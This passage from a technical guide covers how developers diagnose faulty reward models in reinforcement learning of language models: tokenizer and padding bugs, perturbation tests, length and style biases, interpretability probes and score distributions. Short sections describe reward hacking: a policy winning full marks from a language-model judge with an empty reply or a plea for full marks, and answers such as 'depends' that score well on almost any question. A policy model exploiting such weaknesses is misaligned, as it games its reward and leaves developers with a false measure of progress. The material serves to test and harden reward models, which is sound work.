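The margin fell by between 1.4 and 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five models. In Tulu-3 it fell by 0.57, about half of an already small margin. Removing the marker at the start of the text changed the margin by at most 0.12. The experiment replaced the prompt and kept the response, while an off-topic extreme pair keeps the prompt and replaces the response, but a model whose scores no longer reflect the mismatch in one test will probably have the same problem in the other. A missing marker is also easy to overlook, because in four of the five models the share of score variance between prompts changed by only about 0.12 or less.

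The marker can be lost unintentionally. The RewardBench developers found a tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, that cut off the end of long inputs, including the marker. It did not add the marker back even though they had turned on the setting for this. Responses that hit the length limit during reinforcement learning also lack the marker, unless the code that formats them for scoring adds one.

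Padding is another source of error. To save time, software scores texts in batches and pads the shorter ones with dummy tokens, which should not affect the result. The developers began investigating after a user got accuracies of 42.9, 47.6 and 48.0 per cent from the same model and data with batches of one, two and three. When they put five copies of the same text into a batch, a model from the DeBERTa family returned scores of −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57, without a warning. Under GRPO, those five identical responses would receive clearly different advantages. A model of another type returned the same score all five times.

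Developers can repeat this test in a few minutes by scoring a response alone, then as five copies in one batch, then alongside a much longer text. The response's score should barely change. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored three models on a different type of graphics processor and at higher numerical precision, and the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or more. Hardware and rounding are therefore unlikely to explain why a reward model fails to rank an obviously good response above an obviously bad one.

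Interconnects reports that padding on the left and turning off truncation made results more stable. A strong, correctly implemented model then scored between 76.4 and 77.6 per cent across batch sizes, with an average margin of about 2.6 throughout. The developers still expect errors of 1 to 3 per cent in most accuracy figures. Rankings are most likely to flip for pairs with small margins.

The score may also come from the wrong output. Many developers load reward models through a general class for text classification, which returns one number per category. A plain reward model should have one category, but the RewardBench developers found that many public ones have more. Sometimes the extra outputs are deliberate, as in ArmoRM, which has separate outputs for qualities such as helpfulness, plus a combined score. Moving a response to an unrelated prompt lowered ArmoRM's helpfulness output by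 3.6 standard deviations but its combined score by only 2.3. Code that reads the wrong output can run without an error message.

A wrong chat template, the format that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, can be harder to spot. When the RewardBench developers scored the cost model with an incorrect template, its accuracy changed by one or two percentage points, but the average score of the preferred responses fell from 3.61 to 2.68 and the size of the margin roughly halved. Printing the exact text the model receives and comparing it with the documented format will catch this mistake even when accuracy barely changes.

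For a public reward model, developers can also try to reproduce a published benchmark result. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski made twelve such comparisons across seven models and came within one percentage point of the published result every time. A match shows that the model loads correctly in the benchmark script, but the training loop may format text differently, so it needs its own test.

### What deliberate edits have revealed

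Researchers have long used small, controlled changes to find out what a reward model's score depends on. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tested reward models for summaries of online posts. The models scored the original summary above a version with people's roles swapped 93 to 97 per cent of the time. They were less reliable on shuffled sentences, scoring the first three sentences of a post above the same sentences in random order 68 to 76 per cent of the time. For three sentences picked at random, the figure was 61 to 76 per cent.

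The lower figures don't necessarily mean the reward model is faulty. Three sentences often still make sense in another order, especially if they were disconnected to begin with. Shuffling the words, or many sentences, makes a better pair for this test because one response is more obviously bad.

The team also asked people to improve existing summaries. A 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher about as often as other people preferred it when they didn't know which version had been edited. Although the reward models agreed with people on these realistic edits, they sometimes gave higher scores to poor artificial summaries.

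In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) instead edited pairs from RewardBench in ways that shouldn't change the ranking, then checked whether it changed. They used 28 kinds of edit, from adding extra spaces to rewriting sentences, and tested ten reward models that were among the best on RewardBench in December 2024. The table gives the accuracy of two of these models before and after seven of the edits.

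| Edit | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | InternLM2-20B-Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 89% → 89% |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 91% → 87% | 88% → 82% |
| Paraphrase of prompt and responses | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% |
| Comment "bad" on every line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% |
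| Comment "bad" on the correct program, "good" on the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% |

The last two rows show that the comments did not simply confuse these two models, since adding the same comment to both programs hardly changed their accuracy. When the comments contradicted the quality of the code, Skywork's accuracy dropped far below 50 per cent. In an extreme-pair test, accuracy that low on one kind of flaw would mean that a superficial cue outweighs the quality of the answer, not that the sign is reversed.

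The mathematics row shows how formatting can distort a test built from extreme pairs. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every correct answer appeared in a box and every wrong one followed a heading. Skywork's score evidently depended partly on that difference, whereas InternLM2's did not. If developers take all their good responses from one language model and all their bad ones from another, a reward model may pass by recognising the format. Making each bad response by editing the good one largely avoids this, provided the edits don't introduce a consistent difference in format.

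Not every drop in the table counts against the reward model, because an automatic paraphrase can change the meaning and Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample by hand. But swapping in lookalike letters leaves the text unchanged to a human reader, and that edit lowered both models' accuracy to close to chance.

As a repair, they trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. If s is the human rating and ỹ the paraphrase of response y, the training loss for one response is

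( r(x, y) − s )² + α · ( r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ) )²

with α set to 10. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, the edits lowered the accuracy of an ordinary reward model by 16.6 percentage points and that of the repaired one by 8.7. The repair had a cost, since accuracy on the original pairs fell from 70.6 to 66.4 per cent. When each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, or supplied such picks for supervised training, a language model acting as judge preferred the repaired model's results in up to 59 per cent of comparisons. Wu and colleagues did not try the repaired model in reinforcement learning. The extra term may also pull scores closer together, so it is worth measuring the within-prompt variance again after such training.

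A single added line can change the ranking as well. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 10 after each response and appended random ratings to responses from RewardBench. They compared four conditions:

- the original pairs, without ratings
- the better response with a low rating (0 to 3) against the worse one with a high rating (7 to 10)
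- the better response with a high rating against the same response with a low one
- the worse response with a high rating against the same response with a low one

Both models in the main comparison ranked most original pairs correctly, but they made many more errors when the worse response had the higher confidence rating. When two responses had identical text, the models consistently gave a higher score to the one with the higher confidence rating. This is reasonable for a good response, because the confidence is justified, but it is a fault when the response is bad.

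Leng and colleagues then fine-tuned a reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on good responses and the reverse on bad ones. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against it and another against the original reward model, using the same prompts. On school mathematics problems, the fine-tuned reward model shrank the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. The same method can fix a reward model's reliance on other superficial cues by adding the cue to both good and bad responses, so that it no longer predicts which is better.

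Language models acting as judges need to be tested on an extra set of flawed responses. Some accept replies with no content, such as a lone punctuation mark or a stock opening that announces a solution and then stops, sometimes even when they have the correct answer for comparison. A policy that finds such a reply may earn full marks on nearly every attempt, so the reward jumps and then stalls because the scores are tied. Developers can add a few of these replies to the test, along with one that only asks the judge for full marks. They can also remove the simplest cases with a rule that rejects replies without an answer before they reach the judge.

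### What passing the test proves

If the reward model consistently ranks the good responses above the bad ones, a reversed sign, swapped labels or a missing end marker is unlikely, at least on prompts like those in the test. This result provides little evidence about whether the reward model can make the finer distinctions a run depends on later, because a competent policy rarely writes shuffled or off-topic text.

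Accuracy can fall steeply as the two responses become more alike. In its 2023 report on the language model Llama 2, Meta grouped preference pairs by how much better annotators judged the preferred response to be. The safety reward model ranked about 94 per cent of the "significantly better" pairs correctly, but only about 55 per cent of those with a negligible or uncertain difference. Wu and colleagues' ordinary reward model reached 93.6 per cent on RewardBench's standard chat questions and 70.6 per cent on the harder ones. Accuracy can also be lower on the policy's own responses than on a dataset's, as Razin and colleagues found in their experiments. Even with a perfect ranking, a run can stall if the scores are too close together.

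Developers can bring the test closer to the policy's own level by taking a good response from the current policy and adding one definite error, such as a wrong unit, a missing step or an ignored instruction. By varying the errors from severe to slight, they can find roughly where the reward model's accuracy drops towards 50 per cent. If most of the policy's remaining mistakes are slighter than that, further training against the same reward model is unlikely to correct them.

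## What do the highest- and lowest-scoring responses show?

Test pairs written by a developer reveal only the faults the developer thought to look for. Sorting a large batch of the policy's own responses by score and reading the highest and lowest can reveal others, because this selection doesn't depend on which faults the developer expects.

The highest- and lowest-scoring responses are a good place to look for errors in the scores. Suppose a score is true quality plus an independent error, both roughly normal, and the error accounts for half the variance among responses to a prompt. Then, on average, half of a top response's lead over the others is due to error.

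### Reading the sorted lists

Developers can do this check with the 5,000 responses from the variance measurement, ten to each of 500 prompts. They sort the responses twice, once by raw score and once by the score minus the mean for that prompt. They take the top and bottom 20 from each list, add 20 random responses, and read all 100 in shuffled order with the scores hidden. They note each response's quality, length, format and tone, and whether it refuses the request.

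The two lists can look very different. If three responses to one prompt score 4.1, 4.0 and 3.9, and three responses to another score 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, the first three responses top the list of raw scores. When responses are ranked by score minus their prompt's mean, the one that scored 1.5 comes first, at 1.0 above the mean.

The within-prompt list shows what training with RLOO or GRPO will reinforce, although for GRPO it is better to sort by the advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The raw list shows which kinds of prompt and response get high scores overall. When most of the variance is between prompts, as it was for ArmoRM, the raw list reflects the prompts more than the responses. It can still reveal a cluster of broken or wrongly formatted texts at the bottom.

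A gap between two samples of 20 responses can arise by chance. If a feature is unrelated to the score, a gap at least as wide as 14 of the top 20 against 5 of 20 random ones appears in about 1 per cent of comparisons. A gap at least as wide as 10 against 5 appears in 19 per cent, so someone who checks a dozen features will probably find one or two such gaps by chance.

A real association between a feature and the score may also have a good reason behind it, so the next step is to change the feature without changing the content, then score the text again.

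| What the top responses share | Possible good reason | Matched edit |
|---|---|---|
| Length | They cover more of the question | Add sentences that repeat earlier points |
| Bold text, headings, lists | The steps are easier to follow | Remove the formatting and keep the words |
| Praise or enthusiasm | Few, for most prompts | Delete the opening compliment |
| Refusal | The requests were harmful | Compare with a full answer to a harmless request |

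Developers can compare the average change over about 50 responses with the within-prompt standard deviation, as with the margins on extreme pairs. If the two are similar, the feature alone can reorder many of the policy's responses.

### How much length and format matter

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, split RewardBench pairs by whether the preferred response was longer or shorter than the other. FsfairX, a public reward model, ranked 95.1 per cent of pairs correctly when the preferred response was longer and 77.9 per cent when it was shorter. It ranked 90.8 per cent correctly when the preferred response had more exclamation marks and 71.1 per cent when it had fewer. But a smaller model, GRM-Gemma2-2B, had almost no gap for length (89.9 and 89.3 per cent), so length bias should be measured in each reward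 model. The two groups of pairs may also differ in difficulty, so comparing versions of the same response that differ only in the feature being tested gives better evidence.

Subtracting a penalty for length tends to correct some errors and introduce others. A penalty of 0.001 per character raised FsfairX's accuracy to 85.1 per cent on pairs with a shorter preferred response, but lowered it to 93.5 per cent on the others. A second method estimates the effect of length by regression and subtracts it. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more elaborate style, this raised accuracy from 49.8 to 80.1 per cent. On the easy pairs, where the better response has the more elaborate style, accuracy fell from 88.4 to 59.6 per cent. Shinoda and colleagues' own method, which fixes the activity of fewer than 2 per cent of the model's neurons at median values, avoided most of this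 trade-off but left FsfairX's length gap almost unchanged.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) examines this effect in training. On pairs in which style conflicts with the human preference, five public reward models ranked only 32.8 per cent correctly on average. The test selects for such conflicts, so accuracy on ordinary pairs would be much higher. The team then used GRPO to train the small language model Qwen3-4B against one of the five, a 7-billion-parameter model that had ranked 20.3 per cent of the pairs correctly. The average response grew from 274 to 331 words, but its quality, as judged by Claude Sonnet 5 on a ten-point scale, rose only from 4.24 to 4.29, so the run would have looked stalled by that independent measure.

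Liu and colleagues also edited the reward model's final scoring layer to make it less sensitive to attributes such as length and confidence. Training against the edited version produced responses of 285 words with a quality of 4.53. With a second policy, Llama-3.2-3B, the edit again shortened the responses, from 318 words to 291, but did not change their quality. The edit therefore seems to cut padding fairly reliably, but whether it improves the answers depends on the policy.

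### Scoring every possible one-word answer

A batch of samples contains only responses that the policy generated. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided this limit by scoring every possible single-token response. They used ten highly ranked reward models from RewardBench, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all built on the language models Gemma 2 or Llama 3. For the main prompt, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", each model scored every token in its vocabulary, about 256,000 tokens for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama.

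Two of the models came from the same developer, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope", along with "sonder", a word coined in 2012. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs, profanities and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave some of their lowest scores to words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear mostly in the rejected responses of harmlessness data, so the models learned to mark down the words themselves.

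The team compared the models with people using EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between two reward models, τ averaged 0.55, which means that about 78 per cent of pairs were in the same order. Between a reward model and the website's visitors, it averaged 0.29, or about 65 per cent. The visitors are not a representative sample, which weakens the comparison with people but not the one between models. The top-ranked item was "Unconditional love" for five models, "Sports bra" for one, and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for ArmoRM.

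Changing "greatest" to "best" hardly affected the scores. Many tokens scored badly whether the prompt asked for the greatest or the worst thing ever, so switching between the two did not simply reverse the scores. A few tokens scored well under both prompts, including "sonder" and evasive replies such as "depends". A policy can exploit these answers because they score well on almost any question.

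Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, which suggested that reward models keep some biases of the language models they start from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 54 versions of the prompt and lists of words that psychologists had sorted by theme. Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement relatively higher, and Gemma-based ones ranked words about relationships relatively higher. The difference was moderate (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), and the same pattern appeared in the word probabilities of the original language models, before any preference training.

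They then trained reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of the gap. Two public models still had a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs with a method designed to preserve the base model's abilities. A second reward model is therefore probably a more informative cross-check if it comes from a different model family.

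A serious objection is that the scores for many of these one-word responses may be arbitrary. The prompt asks for one word, so "love" and "freedom" are natural answers, but most of the vocabulary isn't. Reward models are trained on full-length answers, and none has been trained on a stray piece of code as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is. A policy with a drift penalty would never produce such a response anyway.

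Christian and colleagues reply that longer responses show similar patterns. They searched for high- and low-scoring sequences by swapping tokens one at a time, but the results are mostly ungrammatical strings, which are no closer to the training data. The word probabilities are a better reply, because they show the same difference in what the language models tend to write. Neither paper includes a policy trained against these reward models, so the method is more useful for comparing candidate reward models than for explaining why a particular run stalled.

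### Tracing a score to internal features

Sometimes a reader can't identify what the top-scoring responses have in common. An alternative is to examine the reward model's internal activity, as Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) did in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each of six layers of a 7-billion-parameter reward model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, which here held about 32,000 per layer. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts.

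They used gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the score, because removing every feature in turn and rescoring the text would take too long. They then removed the 300 most promising features one at a time to measure their actual effects, and afterward wrote short prompts to check what each feature responded to.

One feature responded to "I don't know", and removing that feature raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the score of almost any web address. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. Telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake also raised the score. Removing the matching features usually eliminated only part of the score difference, so those features do not fully explain the scores.

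The web-address penalty can be traced to the training data. A reader of the post counted the training pairs in which only one response contained a secure web link. The response with the link was rejected in 940 pairs and preferred in 199. Penalising links is reasonable given that data, but it would be a poor rule for a policy that needs to cite sources.

These results come from a weak reward model built on GPT-J, an old language model. Riggs describes the reward model as pretty bad at separating preferred from rejected responses. A stronger reward model might rely less on stock phrases. A reader asked whether sorting the responses and testing a few edits would have found the same faults, but the authors had not made that comparison. Riggs answered that features can show what an edit changed by accident, such as removing the final punctuation when shortening a response. For most stalled runs,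 reading and editing responses should come first because they need no extra training.

### Separating excellent responses from good ones

Late in a run most of the policy's responses are decent, so mistakes among good responses matter more than mistakes among bad ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out how much more. Place the starting policy's responses on a scale from 0 to 1 in order of score, and let q(u) be the true quality rank of the response at position u. If the scores are evenly spread, the optimal policy under a drift penalty β has an average quality of

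∫₀¹ q(u) · e^(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du

The top-scoring tenth of responses receives 15 per cent of the policy's probability when β = 1 and 63 per cent when β = 0.1. The table gives the formula's results for four reward models. A value of 0.90 means the average response is better than 90 per cent of the starting policy's responses.

| β | Correct ranking | Bottom half reversed | Top tenth reversed | Top half reversed |
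|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.51 |

Moving down a column roughly approximates longer training, because a smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point. Reversing the bottom half of the scores barely reduces final quality. Reversing the top tenth lets the policy improve almost normally before it levels off, while reversing the top half makes quality peak early and then decline. The shapes of these trends are more reliable than the numbers, because real scores are not evenly spread and real runs don't reach the exact optimum.

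Zhang and colleagues then tested rubrics that GPT-4.1 had written for each prompt against GPT-4.1's own preferences. The rubrics matched those preferences on 66.2 per cent of response pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3 per cent of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as errors, and many of the stronger model's responses probably met the same criteria, so the lower figure doesn't mean the rubrics ranked most pairs backwards. The stronger model's pairs may also have been closer in quality and harder for any judge.

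To repair the rubric, they took the two highest-scoring responses to a prompt, asked GPT-4.1 what distinguished them, and added the answer to the rubric. In one medical example, two responses tied at 18 points out of 20. The revised rubric included a criterion for urgent imaging, which only one response mentioned, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27. Repeating this with four pairs of strong responses raised agreement on the stronger model's pairs to 49.2 per cent. In long runs on health and finance prompts, policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then declined. Policies trained on rubrics refined with strong and varied responses kept their gains for much longer, including on benchmarks with criteria written by experts.

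Learned reward models were harder to improve this way. Adding 5,000 pairs of responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 5,000 pairs from the policy raised the trained policy's win rate on health questions from 26.8 to 30.7 per cent but did not change its score on the expert benchmark HealthBench. The reward model had probably learned more about the style of strong answers than about their content.

When a run improves and then levels off, developers can check for this fault using the responses they have already sorted. For each of 100 prompts, two readers compare the two highest-scoring responses and then two random ones, without seeing the scores. If the readers agree with each other on the top pairs but the reward model's scores match their choices only about half the time, the scores no longer give the policy a useful training signal. If the readers also disagree with each other, a better reward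 model trained on the same kind of judgement would be unlikely to help.

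## What does the distribution of scores reveal?

A histogram of the reward model's scores can show faults that no single response would, such as scores packed into a narrow band or cut off at the top of the scale. It covers thousands of responses, while reading the highest- and lowest-scoring ones covers only a few dozen. It needs no new data, because the earlier checks already scored the held-out preference pairs and the policy's responses.

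### Which plots to make

| Plot | Data | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | Every response in the held-out preference pairs | Spikes, pile-ups, outliers, separate humps |
| Preferred and rejected scores, overlaid | The same responses | How far the preferred scores lie to the right |
| Margins | One value per preference pair | The share below zero and the typical size |
| The policy's scores | Ten responses to each of 500 training prompts, at the start and at each saved checkpoint | Shifts and changes in width |
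| The policy's scores minus each prompt's mean | The same responses | The differences that RLOO and GRPO use |

The policy plots should use the same prompts, sampling temperature, length limit and axis at every checkpoint.

The margin plot shows how far apart the two scores in each pair are, which pairwise accuracy leaves out. Suppose two reward models score the same five pairs, and a developer divides each model's scores by their standard deviation to make the margins comparable.

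| Pair | Margin, model A | Margin, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 5 | −0.3 | −1.5 |

Both models have an accuracy of 80 per cent, but the average margin is 0.9 for A and −0.2 for B. If RLOO used each pair as a group of two, the size of each advantage would equal the size of the margin. Model A's four correct rankings have margins that add up to 4.8, while its one mistake has a margin of 0.3 in the wrong direction. For model B, the correct rankings add up to only 0.5 and the mistake is 1.5, so the mistake outweighs them. GRPO would treat the two models alike here, because dividing by the standard deviation of a two-response group turns every advantage into +1 or −1. In larger groups, the relative sizes of the gaps between scores would still affect the advantages.

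### Why the raw numbers can't be compared

An average score of 8 from one Bradley-Terry reward model doesn't indicate better responses than an average of −3 from another, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change its training loss.

The scale of the scores is only slightly more informative. In theory, the margin between two scores is the log odds that a judge prefers the higher-scoring response, so a margin of 1 should correspond to 73 per cent agreement and a margin of 2 to 88 per cent. But a model that already ranks its training pairs correctly can keep lowering its loss by stretching its scores. The loss on a correctly ranked pair is 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.13 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. The scale therefore depends on how long and with what settings the developers trained the model. They can check the scale by grouping held-out pairs by margin. If the model ranks only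 70 per cent of pairs correctly when the scores differ by about 2, its margins are too large for its accuracy.

Score thresholds are also hard to reuse. For each of six reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold that kept 30 per cent of the responses in one half of HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses. The same thresholds kept 26 to 35 per cent of the other half, but five of the six kept 46 to 60 per cent of the responses in HelpSteer2. Some of that difference may reflect the quality of the responses, since the two datasets contain responses from different language models. Even so, a rule such as "discard everything below 2" needs resetting for each new dataset.

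To compare reward models, developers can have each one score the same fixed set of responses, then subtract that model's mean score and divide by its standard deviation. Outliers can distort these standardized scores. If 5,000 scores have a standard deviation of 1 and five more responses score 100, the standard deviation rises to about 3.3 and every ordinary margin looks less than a third as large. The median and the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) are safer. When comparing checkpoints of one run, developers should calculate these constants once, from the starting policy, because recalculating them at each checkpoint would erase the changes they want to see.

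### Reading the shapes

A narrow spike means nearly all responses score about the same. Adding the extreme pairs to the plot helps explain why. If the obviously bad responses fall far to the left of the spike, the reward model can detect poor work, and the policy's responses are probably similar in quality. If the bad responses fall inside the spike, the fault is in the reward model or the code around it.

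Rounding can make a spike worse. Many reward models run in bfloat16, a low-precision number format in which values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. A histogram of scores near 20 then shows evenly spaced bars, and many scores tie exactly. Between 1 and 2 the spacing is only 0.008, so an arbitrary offset that shifts scores to larger values can lose real information. Computing the final layer at higher precision avoids this.

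Scores that pile up at one end have usually hit a limit of the scale. Some training code passes scores through a sigmoid, which turns raw scores of 6 and 8 into 0.998 and 0.9997, so a gap of 2 shrinks to 0.002. Plotting the raw scores shows whether the sigmoid caused the pile-up. If the reward comes from a program or a rubric, the tasks may be too hard or too easy. WalkingLabs suggests partial credit or easier starting tasks when almost every reward is 0, and harder tasks or separately scored criteria when almost every reward is 1.

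Two humps in the score distribution can be a good sign, for example when one contains correct answers and the other wrong ones. They can also reflect differences unrelated to quality, such as language, which model wrote the response, or whether it hit the length limit. Colouring the histogram bars by each of these features usually identifies the cause. If the humps merge after each prompt's mean score is subtracted, the gap is between prompts, and a policy trained by comparing responses to the same prompt can't learn from it.

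A few huge outliers can obscure every other difference in their groups. Suppose four responses to one prompt score 0, 0.5, 1 and 50. GRPO's advantages are −0.60, −0.58, −0.55 and 1.73, so the first three responses look almost equally bad. Clipping the top score to 2 changes the advantages to −1.18, −0.51, 0.17 and 1.52. The outliers are worth reading and rescoring one at a time before any clipping, in case padding or a missing end marker produced them. The clipping limit also needs occasional review, because as the policy improves, responses that score above the limit will tie.

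Preferred and rejected scores can overlap almost entirely even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Suppose the average scores of different prompts are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 3, and every preferred response scores exactly 1 point above its rejected partner. Pairwise accuracy is 100 per cent, but a preferred response outscores a rejected response to a different prompt only 59 per cent of the time, so the two histograms nearly coincide. The margin plot shows whether the overlap is harmless. If the margins also centre on zero, the ranking is close to guesswork, and extreme pairs can show whether the reward model is broken or the preference pairs are just very hard to separate.

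### Where extreme scores come from

The last layer of a reward model computes the score from two lists of numbers. One is the hidden state h, which the language model produces at the last token, and the other is the layer's own weights w. The score is

r = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ

where ‖w‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths of the two lists, seen as vectors, and ψ is the angle between them. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, found that ‖w‖ was still close to its initial value of 1 after training. Very high or low scores must therefore come from long hidden states. Bradley-Terry training kept pushing the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses further apart, and it did so unevenly, leaving a tail of very large distances.

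To test whether this harms the ranking, they trained reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 51,200 examples from UltraFeedback, using ArmoRM in place of human judgement. They compared the ordinary loss with four variants.

| Change to the loss | Agreement with ArmoRM, compared with the ordinary loss |
|---|---|
| Extra terms that push preferred scores up and rejected scores down | Lower accuracy throughout |
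| No further gain once a margin reaches a set limit | Sometimes higher on responses from unfamiliar language models |
| Margin divided by the size of the two scores | Lower in every setting |
| Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation | Best in every setting |

The last variant, which Hong and colleagues proposed, adds a penalty for each batch of B preference pairs:

λ · ( average of all 2B scores in the batch )²

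They argue that this pulls in extreme scores, but the formula as printed acts only on the batch average. It pushes every score by the same amount, and a pair with scores of +50 and −50 adds nothing to the penalty. Over many random batches, the squared average has expected value μ² + v/B, where μ is the overall mean score and v is the variance of the pairs' average scores. The penalty therefore mainly fixes the zero point that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves free and discourages different prompts from having very different averages. Hidden-state lengths did vary less in the regularised models, but the stated explanation seems incomplete.

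The regularised reward model also worked better in reinforcement learning. Hong and colleagues used RLOO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against each of two 3-billion-parameter reward models, one with the penalty and one without. Both training rewards kept rising. ArmoRM's score also rose throughout with the regularised model, but it levelled off in the second half of the run with the ordinary one. Hong and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model's scores become unreliable in the high range, where hidden states tend to be long.

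The benefit was less clear for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a stronger preference dataset. On RM-Bench, the penalty raised accuracy on the hard pairs from 47.8 to 55.7 per cent but lowered it on the easy pairs from 88.4 to 81.9 per cent, and overall accuracy stayed at about 70 per cent. In the hard pairs, the worse response has the more appealing style, so the penalty seems to have weakened the model's preference for style more than it improved its overall ability to identify the better response. After RLOO training, the policy's responses on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 40 per cent shorter and its win rate rose by 7 per cent, which is consistent with this interpretation.

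### Differences too small to mean anything

Many prompts have several equally good answers. If a prompt asks for any 2019 Wimbledon winner, the women's singles champion and a men's doubles champion are both correct, but a reward model will almost always score one higher. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this oversensitivity and propose replacing the single accuracy figure with two measures. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two responses scores higher, and specificity is the probability that two equally good responses tie.

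A reward model can rank responses perfectly by quality and still be oversensitive. Suppose quality comes in whole levels, each level adds s points to the score, and every score contains uniform noise between −s/2 and s/2. A better response then always outscores a worse one, but equally good responses almost never tie. A simple remedy is to treat any gap smaller than ε · s as a tie. Discriminative ability then becomes 1 − ε²/2 for responses one level apart, and specificity becomes ε(2 − ε).

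| Tolerance ε | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 1/3 | 94% | 56% | 75% |
| 2/3 | 78% | 89% | 83% |

The average never exceeds 83 per cent, whatever the tolerance. When there are only two quality levels, a single cut-off halfway between them gives 100 per cent on both measures. Grouping scores into levels can therefore work better than ignoring small gaps between scores.

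In practice nobody knows where the levels are, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them with Monte Carlo dropout, which scores each response several times while randomly switching off parts of the network. The variation between runs shows how uncertain each score is. The method then groups responses to a prompt so that any two in a group are likely to have nearly equal scores. It numbers the groups from lowest to highest average score and replaces each response's score with its group's number. Scores of 2.1, 2.0, 1.2 and 1.1 might become 1, 1, 0 and 0. Near-ties such as 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499, whose differences GRPO would otherwise magnify, would probably form one group with advantages of zero.

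The method reduced oversensitivity on the part of RewardBench 2 that contains equally correct answers, but it also modestly reduced discriminative ability. In a simulated task, the team mixed a reward for following instructions with an irrelevant reward for style. A policy trained on the raw mixture over-optimised style and followed the instructions less well, while one trained on the grouped scores kept following them. In more realistic runs, measured on instruction following and two mathematics benchmarks, grouped rewards were never significantly worse than raw ones and were often much better.

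These results qualify the earlier finding that high within-prompt variance speeds up training, since variance among equally good responses only trains the policy on noise. But dropout detects only uncertainty, so a reward model with a large and consistent preference for long answers would probably still place them in a higher group. Replacing scores with ranks also discards the size of the gaps, so a slightly better response and a far better one can receive the same reward.

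A quicker test uses the noise estimate from harmless edits. If such edits make each score vary with a standard deviation of 0.10, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Gaps below roughly 0.28, or two standard deviations, are then hard to distinguish from noise. Developers can estimate how much of the training signal is doubtful from the share of within-prompt gaps below that size.

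### Ties from language-model judges

Judges that rate responses on a short scale have the opposite problem. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked three open language models to rate the helpfulness of HelpSteer2 responses from 1 to 5. They scored each response by averaging the five ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one.

| Judge | Responses for which 5 was the most probable rating | Median score |
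|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55% | 4.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77% | 4.83 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 69% | 4.89 |

If training code kept only the most probable rating, more than half the responses would tie at the top. Averaging the ratings, weighted by their probabilities, avoids most exact ties but still leaves the scores bunched near 5. Suppose one response has a 95 per cent chance of a 5 and a 5 per cent chance of a 4, while another has chances of 80 and 20 per cent. Their averages are 4.95 and 4.80. Using the log-odds of a 5 instead gives 2.94 and 1.39, which spreads out responses near the top. It can also magnify noise, so these gaps need to be tested against noise like any others.

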